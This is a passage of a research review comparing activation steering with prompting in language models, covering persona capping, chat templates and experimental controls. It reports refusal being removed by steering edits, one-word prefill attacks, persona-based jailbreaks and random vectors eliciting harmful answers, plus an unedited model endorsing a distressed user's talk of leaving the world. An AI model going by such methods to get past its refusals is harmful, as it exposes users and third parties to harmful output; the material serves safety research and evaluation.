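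In one conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and spoke of leaving the world behind. The unedited model endorsed the idea, while the capped one recognised signs of serious distress and encouraged contact with other people. In another, the user cast Qwen as a broker of insider information. The capped model still accepted the role, but it refused or redirected the unethical requests. So the persona that capping protects is closer to a set of limits on conduct than to a name or a manner of speaking. The researchers replayed the original user's messages word for word, so these comparisons don't show how a user would have responded to the capped model.

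### The axis in other languages

The threshold also depends on the language. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate axis for Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent runs in Swahili agreed at 0.886, so noise explains only part of its low figure. Languages that appear less on the web generally had axes less similar to the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.621 despite its large share of web text.

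They then compared the model's ordinary replies with the threshold computed from English. English replies were above it on average, but replies in all 30 other languages were below. An English cap would therefore alter the model's normal behaviour in all of those languages, especially those with little web text. They didn't apply the cap to test whether this would do any harm.

Using the wrong language's axis mattered less for steering. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant, a language's own axis produced a rate of harmful responses only 2.1 percentage points higher than the English axis. No human checked the translations, so some of the difference between axes may come from the translations rather than the model.

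### A loose tether

Lu and colleagues take their results as evidence that post-training moves a model into one region of the space of personas but only loosely tethers it there. The success of the attacks and the drift in ordinary conversations support this. But there is also some pull back towards the assistant. In the conversation about insider trading, the uncapped Qwen moved back along the axis as the user asked for ordinary explanations. When the user later asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

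If the persona is only loosely attached, this may be because post-training selected it from characters the model could already play. To look for the axis before post-training, Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with directions taken from the post-trained versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant led to more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. For openings that required a self-description, the steered models used words like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful" more often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

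A second test gave even closer agreement but is weaker evidence. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on replies written by the post-trained version, and the role vectors from the two models had cosine similarities above 0.99. This shows that the base model represents the differences between characters when it processes such text, but not that it would adopt those characters or treat the assistant as its default.

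Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four persona vectors (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B, using checkpoints released by its developers. They could extract working vectors after about 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may exist earlier, since the method only works on a model that can write coherent text. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but they could still steer the fully post-trained model. Humour developed more slowly and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

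They also compared the stages of post-training. Steering towards evil or sycophancy lost most of its effect during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The earlier instruction fine-tuning weakened only the impolite persona, and the later reinforcement learning made little further difference. The result fits Moskvoretskii and colleagues' description of post-training as turning the volume of a persona up or down, although a direction can keep working after training even if the model now uses it differently.

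### The chat template as a switch

Part of the assistant persona depends on formatting that most users never see. Chat software wraps each message in a chat template, a set of fixed markers showing who is speaking. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested how eight post-trained models of up to 9 billion parameters behave without these markers. The prompts invited the models to talk about themselves, and a judge recorded whether each reply contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", or claimed an inner life, such as by saying "I feel".

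| Model and format | Disclaimer | Claim of inner life |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Post-trained, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Post-trained, chat template | 53% | 1% |

Post-training and the template both contributed to the 41-point rise in disclaimers. Of that rise, 24 points appeared without the template, and adding it produced the other 17. The template contains no instruction to disclaim, so its effect presumably comes from post-training, where its markers accompany the assistant's replies. Comparisons of prompts and activation edits should therefore use the same template throughout, because a different format may change the persona before either method is applied.

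Maczan then looked for a direction that would reproduce the switch in three of the models, using the difference in means between replies with and without a disclaimer. Adding it to models running without the template raised disclaimers to the level the template gives, or above it:

| Model | No template | No template, direction added | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% |
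| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% |

The close match for Llama and Gemma is striking, especially since Maczan chose the steering strength for a strong effect with few broken replies, not to match the template. But similar rates don't prove that the template works through this direction. When Maczan subtracted the direction from Gemma with the template in place, disclaimers fell only to 65%, well above the 52% without a template. The usable range of strengths was also narrow. Half the chosen strength had almost no effect, and one and a half times that strength broke 15% of replies.

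On Qwen, subtracting the direction with the template present lowered disclaimers by 10 points, but adding a random vector of the same length lowered them by 25. The reduction is therefore no evidence that the direction is special. Adding the direction raised disclaimers by 30 points, which is better evidence because the random vector lowered them.

Disclaimers and claims of inner life seem to be separate behaviours rather than opposite ends of one scale. The activation directions for the two had cosine similarities between 0.17 and 0.44, and removing the disclaimer direction mostly left claims of inner life unchanged. So an edit that stops a model from calling itself an AI won't necessarily make it claim feelings, and a test of the persona should score the two separately.

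### Why some personas hold and others give way

Lu and colleagues' persona-based attacks had high success rates, but the personas that Maiya and colleagues trained withstood instructions to drop their role. The two studies differed most in their attacks. Maiya and colleagues told a model to stop performing and be natural, without giving it another character to play, while Lu and colleagues' attacks supplied a new character with reasons to comply. A detailed role may well be easier for a model to follow than a request to have none.

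Maiya and colleagues tested whether a custom persona could resist a pull back to the ordinary assistant, while Lu and colleagues tested whether the ordinary assistant could resist being pulled away. A model that resists one pull may not resist the other.

The two studies also differed in their models and training. Maiya and colleagues trained small models specifically to hold one character. Lu and colleagues used larger models as their developers released them, after post-training with many other aims. More focused training may make a persona more stable, but the comparison can't establish this because the attacks also differed.

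Finally, the studies measured different things. A sarcasm classifier would count a sarcastic reply containing harmful advice as a success for the persona, while a judge of harm would count it as a failure. The obvious next experiment is to run both kinds of attack on both kinds of model and score every reply for character and harm.

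## Making the comparison between prompts and edits fair

In many comparisons so far, researchers tuned the edit but tried only one prompt or a fixed set of prompts. When the edit works better, the behaviour may be resistant to prompts, or the researchers may simply have had more control over the activations than over the text.

Saying that edits give more control than prompts could mean several things. An edit may set more of the model's input than a prompt of similar size. It may put the model into a state that no prompt can produce. Or prompts and edits may change the same internal quantity, with the edit changing it more.

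### How much control each method offers

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measures how much text an attacker can dictate by changing activations. The attacker edits the vectors at *a* token positions, just after the model converts the tokens into vectors, and tries to make the model produce an exact string of *t* random tokens.

Counting bits gives the expected relationship. Each vector contains d numbers of p bits each, so the attacker sets a × d × p bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂ V bits, so the target string contains t × log₂ V bits. If the attacker needs χ bits of input for every bit of output, then

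a × d × p = χ × t × log₂ V

and solving for t gives

t = κa, where κ = dp / (χ log₂ V)

The length of text the attacker can dictate, t, should therefore grow in proportion to the number of edited positions. Fort found roughly this pattern in eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, taking t as the length at which half the attacks succeeded.

A model with 70 million parameters illustrates the formula. Its activation vector at each position has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits in total, whereas a token from its vocabulary of about 50,000 carries about 16 bits. Editing the activations at one position controlled about 24 output tokens. When Fort replaced tokens in the prompt instead, it took about 8 of them to control one output token. An edited position therefore controlled about 200 times as many output tokens as a replaced prompt token.

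But the edit also had about 500 times as many bits to work with. It needed 21.7 bits of input per bit of output, and the text needed 8.3, so text was 2.6 times as efficient. The paper's list of contributions puts the two attacks "within a factor of 2" of each other, but the results don't support that figure, and the discussion of them gives 2.6. The 2.6 figure assumes that the model uses all 16 bits of each activation, which Fort doubts. If it used only about 6, the two methods would be equally efficient.

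Newer models can extract far more from one vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, optimised an input vector for each text until the model could reproduce the text from it. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector, or up to 792 tokens of random words. This is still well below the limit set by the number of bits in a vector. For Llama 3.2 1B, that limit is about 1,931 tokens, and the vector contributed about 295 tokens on random words, or 15% of the limit.

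These experiments made models produce exact text, which takes much more control than changing a trained-in behaviour. Whether a model refuses is roughly one bit, and at Fort's rate half a token of prompt would supply enough control. That estimate shouldn't be taken literally, because the attacks aimed at random text, not at behaviour that training had made hard to change. Even so, when a whole paragraph of instructions fails, a shortage of bits is unlikely to be the reason. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) also found that short prompts offer a lot of control. When a model was given the start of a Wikipedia passage, adding ten or fewer tokens could make it produce the passage's actual next token more than 97% of the time.

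Mishra and colleagues tested this more directly with refusal. On 572 harmful requests, they tried both steering against refusal and a text attack that forces the model to begin its reply with one particular word. The table compares the success rates for four of their seven models.

| Model | No attack | One word | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
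| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, adversarially trained | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The scores come from matching refusal phrases, so they probably overstate how often the replies were harmful. The attack also requires control over how the reply begins, which many chat services don't give their users. Still, on the ordinary Llama 3 8B, a single token did nearly as much as the edit. Developers had further trained the model in the last row to behave well while an adversary disturbed its activations. This blocked the one-token attack entirely but left steering mostly effective. Since the extra training didn't change how many bits a token or an activation holds, the large gap between the two methods in that model can't come from capacity alone.

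Good edits are also easier to find than good prompts. Activations vary continuously, so Fort could improve an edit by following its gradient for 300 steps. The token search had to try the whole vocabulary at every position, which took about 400,000 evaluations for an eight-token attack. If a prompt fails where an edit succeeds, there may still be a prompt that works but that nobody has found.

### Whether a prompt could produce the edited state

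*GenCtrl* (2026) uses the reachable set, a concept from control theory, to describe what prompts can do. This set contains every output that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given starting point. Since prompts consist of discrete tokens, the set is countable, meaning that one could in principle list its members. Activations can vary continuously, so no list could contain all their possible values. Mishra and colleagues use this difference to prove that edited states almost never match a state that a prompt produces.

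The easiest case to analyse is a random steering vector, which has zero probability of moving the activations to a state that a prompt could produce. Prompts can produce only countably many states, and these points together have zero volume in activation space.

Real steering vectors need a further argument because researchers compute them from the model's own activations. Let s be the prompt that the experimenter steers, s′ any other prompt, Θ the model's weights, F the activation at the chosen position and v the difference-in-means vector. Then define

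g(Θ) = ‖F(s′; Θ) − (F(s; Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

The steered state matches the state from s′ only if g is zero. If the model's MLPs use smooth functions, g is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw almost surely misses. Mishra and colleagues therefore only have to construct, for each type of prompt pair, one setting of the weights at which g isn't zero. For randomly drawn weights, a match then has probability zero. There are countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero. To extend the result to trained models, they rely on an earlier proof that a finite number of training steps preserves the related property that different prompts give different states.

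They also consider a vector chosen to force a match at one token position. Even then, the steered and natural states almost surely differ at the next position.

The theorem treats activations as real numbers, although computers store them with finite precision. It covers adding a vector but not ablation or capping. Capping changes an activation only if it is on the wrong side of the threshold, so a capped model can remain in a state that a prompt produced.

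Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. One method tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until the activation matches. It recovered the original prompts from unedited activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead chose the nearest token at each position, they mostly got back the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply. This search only considers prompts of the same length as the original.

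To test longer prompts, they put up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the request itself. On Llama 3.2 1B, 32 or more examples often got the model to comply, but adding examples moved the activations further from the steered ones. A long prompt changes activations in many ways that have nothing to do with refusal, so total distance is an imprecise measure of its effect on refusal. Arditi and colleagues looked only at the refusal direction and found that a successful suffix lowered the component along it, much as an edit would.

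The theorem leaves open whether prompts can match what edits achieve. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, a prompt could produce a state so close to the edited one that the difference has no practical effect. Only finitely many prompts fit into a model's context window, so such a prompt may not always exist, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question to future work. The theorem also applies to edits of any size. Adding a vector a billionth as long as usual would take the model to a state that no prompt produces, but its behaviour would almost certainly stay the same. So the fact that no prompt produces the edited state isn't enough to explain why an edit works.

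A model can also produce the same text from different activations. When Mishra and colleagues told Llama 3.2 1B to copy out a steered reply, it did so word for word, but its activations didn't match the steered ones. The prompt already contained the reply, so this result doesn't show whether a prompt can remove refusal.

An edit can reproduce some of a prompt's effect. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) starts with 30 prompts, each with a suffix optimised by an automated search to make Gemma 2 2B answer in German. Subtracting the activations without the suffix from those with it gave a steering vector for each prompt. Used in place of the suffix, these vectors produced German 50% or 63% of the time, depending on their strength. Averaging all 30 vectors raised these rates to 67% and 80%.

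The experimenter also influences how close an edit stays to natural states. Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line, but natural activations may lie along a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), edits that followed the curve gave outputs more like those of an unedited model. Such edits are probably a better basis for inferring what prompts might do.

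To test whether prompts can produce a behaviour, it is better to measure the behaviour directly. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes an experiment on how formally Gemma 3 4B writes when given corrections over five turns. The levels of formality that could be reached from at least 90% of starting contexts covered barely half the range. This limit applies only to this kind of feedback, which included no examples of the desired style. But it shows that text can fail to control even a simple property that we have no obvious reason to expect post-training to make resistant to change.

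### Prompts and edits as changes in belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that prompts and edits change the same quantity, which it calls the model's belief in a concept, such as a narcissistic persona. In practice, this is the probability that the model will answer as that persona would.

The theory is easiest to state in log odds. If a behaviour has probability p, its log odds are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. By Bayes' rule, the log odds after seeing some evidence are the prior log odds plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues write

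log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the starting point, or prior, which post-training can push far below zero. N is the number of examples in the prompt, γ sets how much they count, and α sets how quickly further examples lose their effect. The last term is the steering strength m times its effect per unit, a. Examples add evidence, while steering shifts the prior by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

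Suppose that training has left a behaviour with log odds of −6, a probability of about 0.25%. A prompt that adds 2 brings the log odds to −4, or about 2%. Steering that adds 8 to the original −6 brings them to +2, or 88%. The edit moved the log odds four times as far as the prompt did, but the percentages make the difference look much larger. If the log odds had started at −1, the same prompt would have raised the probability from 27% to 73%.

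A result of "2% against 88%" therefore doesn't show that prompts and edits work differently. Researchers should report the change in log odds along with the percentages. They need a fairly large number of replies to do this, because the log odds are infinite when the observed rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

The formula also predicts how many examples it takes to make the behaviour more likely than not:

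N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

If b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the number of examples needed without steering is 6², or 36. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds lowers that number to 3², or 9. An edit too weak to change the behaviour on its own could therefore make a model much easier to influence with text.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas that post-training tends to suppress, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They showed the model up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, steered it at different strengths, and asked it to answer yes or no to whether it would make a given statement. They then fitted the formula's four constants and predicted the results at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the number of examples needed.

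This is impressive for such a simple formula, although a high correlation is easier to get when most of the curves rise smoothly from near 0 to near 1. The theory covers only concepts with two alternatives, prompts made of examples instead of instructions, and moderate steering strengths. Steering had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini. A yes-or-no answer is a poor substitute for a long reply, as the early refusal experiments showed.

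Mishra and colleagues object that prompting and steering can't be equivalent if steering leads to internal states that no set of examples reproduces. They are right about the internal states, but the formula predicts average behaviour, and two different states can give the same log odds. The two results are compatible as long as nobody reads the formula as describing everything that happens inside the model.

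The formula could even describe the adversarially trained Llama 3, where one word had no effect but steering still worked. Training might have made this kind of text have very little effect while leaving the effect of steering almost unchanged. This is only a guess, because nobody has fitted the formula to that model. If it is right, the asymmetry in that model would be a real result of its training, measurable as a difference between two constants in the formula.

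### When steering and prompting coincide

Zhu and Zhu proved a match between an edit and a prompt token in a single attention head, but this match is harder to keep for longer prompts. In their experiments on OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens and the number of edited positions. Each extra token can restrict the set of later states for which the match holds.

A prompt also acts only through the context, while steering usually edits activations at every token of the reply. Zhu and Zhu tried what they call prefix steering, which edits activations at the last token of the prompt, or at five tokens starting there, and then stops. Across four models and five tasks, these short edits often kept much of full steering's control and did less damage to the models' general abilities. Some of the harm people attribute to steering may come from repeating it at every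 token.

A short edit can have a lasting effect because the model continues from its own text. In one example, editing a single position made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then wrote the rest of a refusal without further edits. Short edits also influenced the format of final answers that came after reasoning, and the researchers don't know whether this later effect comes from the generated text or from some lasting change in the activations.

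Their results also suggest that the kind of behaviour matters. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Steering did better at making models refuse harmful requests and give the final answer in plain text. The two formatting tasks are nearly identical, but Zhu and Zhu suggest that models may already have a habit of boxing their answers. Whether a prompt is enough may depend on whether it agrees with the model's habits. Each task had only one fixed instruction, so a better-worded one might have narrowed the gap.

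Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treated a prompt as an edit. They ran the same reply through a model with and without an instruction and subtracted the activations to find the change that the instruction makes at each token. This change was large on some tokens and almost zero on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

They then trained edits to imitate this pattern:

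h → h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·z

The vector z sets the direction of the edit, and the term with w and b sets its strength for each token based on the activation h. If that term is zero, that token's activation is unchanged. The training data contained only prompted replies that were coherent and showed the desired trait.

Stronger steering usually produces more of a trait but less coherent text, so Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the strength of each edit until the edited model's replies were as coherent as the prompted model's. The table gives the average scores for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), out of 100.

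| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained edit, fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained edit, strength set per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained edit, fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained edit, strength set per token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

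At equal coherence, the standard difference-in-means edit did much worse than a prompt, even though post-training discourages at least two of the three traits. Setting the edit's strength separately for each token helped when the edit was applied at one layer but made little consistent difference when it was applied at every layer. Most of the improvement over the standard edit therefore came from training the vector and using more layers.

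The trained edits also help answer a question Mishra and colleagues left open, which is how close edited activations come to prompted ones. For sycophancy on Llama 3.2 3B, Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far each edit's activations were from those under the instruction. From about the tenth layer on, the imitating edit applied at all layers came closer than a differently worded instruction for the same trait. So an edited state can be closer to a prompted state than another suitable prompt would be, even if it matches no prompt exactly. This holds for edits trained to imitate prompts, but the standard edits at a single layer left the activations there further from the prompted ones than no edit did.

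This kind of edit failed on some instructions. On a test of formatting instructions, prompting Gemma 2 9B gave 86% compliance, and the best edit alone gave 72%. One direction per layer may not be enough for some of these tasks, and an edit for "use several sections" cannot specify how many. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality, sentiment and features of language. Edits could match or beat prompts when the target was broad, but fell well behind as it became more specific. Refusal is a very broad target, which may be part of why edits do so well on it.

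### What to hold equal

A fair comparison gives both methods the same effort and the same data. If a researcher chooses an edit from 36 combinations of layer and strength, the prompt should be chosen from 36 candidate instructions using the same tuning questions, and both winners should be tested on new questions. Even so, 36 paraphrases of one instruction may explore less than 36 steering settings do, so it is better to plot success against the number of attempts for both methods. A steering vector computed from 100 pairs of examples uses information from all of them, so the prompt should be allowed to include them too. On Llama 3.2 1B, Mishra and colleagues' example prompts began to get past refusal only at 32 examples, so this kind of prompt would have seemed ineffective in a test that stopped at 16.

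Whether an edit or a prompt scores higher can depend on how coherent the edited replies must be. In Heyman and Vandeputte's test on Qwen 2.5 7B, the difference-in-means edit scored 74.8 with replies at a coherence of 80 out of 100, just above the prompt's 71.6. But the prompted replies were more coherent than that, and when the edit had to match their coherence, its score fell to 34.8. The edit would have appeared better than the prompt if the researchers had picked the strongest edit and reported only the trait scores.

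A fair comparison also has to account for side effects on other abilities. For their main comparisons of how long to steer, Zhu and Zhu chose the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unedited model's score on a general test. This limit prevents the worst damage, but a model that scored 50% could still fall to 40%. If the prompt lowers the score by only one point, comparing the two methods on control alone favours the edit. Plotting control against ability at several strengths, as Zhu and Zhu also do, avoids the need to choose one limit. The general test should also cover whatever the edit is most likely to harm, such as agreement with true statements in an experiment on sycophancy.

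How much access each search should have to the model depends on the question. To find out what an ordinary user could do, the prompt search should use only the model's replies, with the edit as a reference for what someone with the weights could do. To find out why the model responds differently to text and edits, both searches should use the weights and gradients. The second comparison should also include a soft prompt, a set of freely adjustable vectors at the input. If a soft prompt works where real tokens fail, the obstacle is probably that text is discrete or hard to search. If even a thorough soft-prompt search fails but an edit halfway through the model succeeds, the layers before the edit are probably blocking the change. Mishra and colleagues tried soft prompts of up to 15 vectors in a preliminary test and couldn't reproduce the steered replies, but they were looking for those exact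 replies rather than any reply that complied.

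## Checking what an edit's effect really shows

An edit can outperform a prompt in a fair comparison for a reason unrelated to the behaviour it targets. For example, a model may stop refusing because the edit weakened refusal, or because the edit left it unable to interpret the request. Researchers need control conditions to distinguish these explanations, but a control can be too easy to pass.

### Random directions of equal size

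The basic control, as in the experiments on sycophancy and persona, is a random vector of the same length. But random vectors also weaken refusal a little. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 harmful requests that both models always refused when unedited. They added 1,000 random vectors, one at a time, halfway through each model. The vectors were 0.75 times as long as the average activation in Llama and half as long in Qwen. On average, Llama then gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen 3.8%. Llama's rate was 13% for requests about fraud and deception but 0.1% for sexual content.

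These vectors can hardly have worked by pushing against the refusal direction. In d dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/√d along any given direction, which is 1/64 for Llama's 4,096 dimensions. A random vector 0.75 times as long as the activation therefore shifts it along the refusal direction by only about 1% of its length. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the vectors interfere with how refusal forms in the early and middle layers, where they had the most effect. There may also be a simpler cause. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding it makes the activation longer by a factor of

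√(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25

Each layer rescales its input to a standard length, which would reduce everything the model had computed so far to about 80% of its strength.

A rate of 4% or 5% is small compared with the effect of Arditi and colleagues' ablation, which stopped most refusals, but it exceeds the three points that Ghandeharioun and colleagues gained with their refusal vector.

In *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, five of six models showed little or no change in refusal when both directions defining the plane were random. This seems to contradict the results above, but the control probably made a much smaller change than Korznikov and colleagues' vectors did. A rotation changes only the part of the activation that lies in the plane, which for a random plane is usually a few percent of the total. Ablating a random direction also changes little, because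 there is almost nothing to remove. A control for ablation should therefore match the size of the change, not just the number of directions.

One random vector is also too few for a comparison. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test with 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They report that 817 of these features produced a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests. A high count is expected even though the average rate was again 4.6%, because at that rate about 99% of the features would have at least one success if successes were independent. The variation between features is more useful to know, since the most effective one worked on 35 requests. An experimenter who has picked the best of many candidate vectors should compare it with the best of many random ones.

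Some edits have a stronger effect than random vectors but a weaker one than better controls. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector meant to make Qwen perform a particular task had a normalised effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector. Three non-random comparison vectors of the same length scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665. In Llama, the intended vector scored 0.824 and none of the comparison vectors exceeded 0.085, so the effect was specific to the intended vector in Llama but not in Qwen.

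Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used three controls on difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in four chat models:

- **A random vector of equal length.** This controls for the size of the edit.
- **A vector computed from shuffled labels.** It comes from the same texts by the same method, so it controls for whatever the procedure would produce without a real contrast.
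- **A vector that disturbs unrelated output equally.** The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

The real vectors did substantially better than all three controls. The third control is the most demanding, because two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. Models also differ in how sensitive they are. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that some larger Qwen models drifted noticeably towards English under random vectors, and recommends judging an edit's effect against that drift.

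*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds a test with the opposite concept. A direction for Paris should make the model favour words about Paris over words about Tokyo, a direction for Tokyo should do the reverse, and random directions should have neither effect.

### Strength, coherence and lost abilities

A result at one strength can overstate or understate an edit's effect. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, the behaviour usually grew more pronounced up to a low or moderate strength and then faded, while the text's coherence and relevance fell throughout. Vectors computed from more examples could be applied more strongly before the text broke down.

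For refusal, the shape of this curve depends on how the judge scores gibberish. Phrase matching counts it as compliance, so the edit appears to keep improving as the model's output becomes incoherent. Korznikov and colleagues counted gibberish as safe. In their test with a single harmful request, Falcon3 7B's rate of harmful answers peaked at 3% and then declined, which could look as if stronger steering had restored refusal. Reporting gibberish as a third category avoids both mistakes.

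Raj chose strengths by a stricter rule. After selecting a layer for its effect on the behaviour, Raj took the strength with the largest effect for which

lower 95% limit of (accuracy with the edit − accuracy without it) ≥ −ε

on each of three general benchmarks, where ε is the permitted loss. Raj then froze the layer and strength and tested them on new questions. An edit passed if it still changed the behaviour and its losses stayed within the limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the edits passed. With 3 points, 72.7% did, and with 5 points, 76.8%.

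The effects on behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the selection data and the new data. Most of the difficulty was therefore in guaranteeing a small loss of ability, and some of that difficulty may come from measurement error. Suppose an edit changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The score stays the same, but the lower confidence limit on the change is still about −1.1 points, so the edit would fail the 1-point test.

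General benchmarks can also miss important damage. At the strength Korznikov and colleagues used, Llama lost less than 1% on MMLU but gave harmful answers it had previously refused. Raj found that some edits stayed within the limits on the three benchmarks but still harmed abilities those benchmarks don't test. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that vectors for behaviours other than refusal can raise the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, and attributes this to overlap with the directions behind refusal. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap for their harmful features, so a small cosine similarity with the refusal direction isn't enough to show that an edit is safe. An experiment on sycophancy or persona should also measure refusal.

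### New questions and new answer formats

Aamir and Bin Adil's sycophancy direction appeared to work only on the conversations that had produced it, so tests on new questions matter. But new questions in the old format can contain the same accidental cue, especially in multiple-choice tests. If the answer showing the behaviour is usually "(A)", the vector may partly represent writing "(A)".

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested whether steering vectors act only on answer letters by changing how the model had to give its answer. Relative to random vectors, steering had a standardised effect of 4.94 in the original format and 0.00 when the answers were reversed. The effect was 5.49 with direct answers and 4.71 with opaque labels, so the vectors were not only about letters. The zero average probably means that the opposing effects of the answer's meaning and its old label cancelled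 out. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* also reports a partial attachment to labels. When the experimenters changed which label stood for which answer, the unedited models followed the new rule, but the effect of steering didn't reverse with it.

Steering can also backfire on some questions even when its average effect is positive. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and found that the effect varied greatly from question to question, and that steering was unreliable overall for many of the behaviours. An average gain of 10 points could mean a small gain on every question, or large gains on some and losses on others. Reporting the share of questions on which the effect was in the intended direction distinguishes the two cases.

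Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would be reliable. One was how closely the differences between individual pairs of examples agreed in direction. The other was how well the two groups separated along the vector. Bas and Novak found no such relationship across their 50 behaviours, where the correlation between separation and success was −0.045. The studies may not really conflict, because Bas and Novak used the raw difference between the groups, while a measure of separability also takes account of the spread within each group:

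separability = distance between the two means / spread within the groups

A difference of 3 separates the groups well if the spread is 1 and poorly if it is 10. The studies also used different models, and one scored multiple-choice answers while the other scored written replies.

A model's questionnaire answers may not reflect its behaviour, either. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same edits while models described their attitude to risk and while they performed risky tasks. They found that largely separate directions controlled the models' self-descriptions and their behaviour. An edit that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore leave its decisions unchanged.

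### A second judge

The method used to score replies can greatly change the measured size of an effect. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) labelled 50 replies from a reasoning model by hand and compared two automatic methods. Searching for phrases from a list of refusals correctly classified every reply that complied but only 36% of refusals. Llama Guard, a safety model, correctly classified 88% of the compliant replies and 84% of the refusals.

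Suppose c is the true rate of compliance, s the share of compliant replies that the judge labels correctly, and t the share of refusals that it labels correctly. The measured rate is then

m = s·c + (1 − t)(1 − c)

With s = 1 and t = 0.36, a model that refused every request would appear to comply with 64% of them. Solving for c gives

c = (m − (1 − t)) / (s + t − 1)

If compliance measured with the phrase list is 80%, the true rate would therefore be about 44%. This correction is rough because it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same before and after the edit. An edit may well change how a model words its refusals, so the hand-labelled sample should include replies from the edited model.

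When Korznikov and colleagues' judge labelled a reply harmful, people agreed 94% of the time, so false alarms explain little of the effect of random vectors. But this figure doesn't measure how many harmful replies the judge missed.

### Behaviours that prompts control better

With these checks in place, edits often do worse than prompts. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested prompts, fine-tuning and many kinds of edit on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The task was to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary instructions. A judge rated each reply for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The researchers chose each edit's strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

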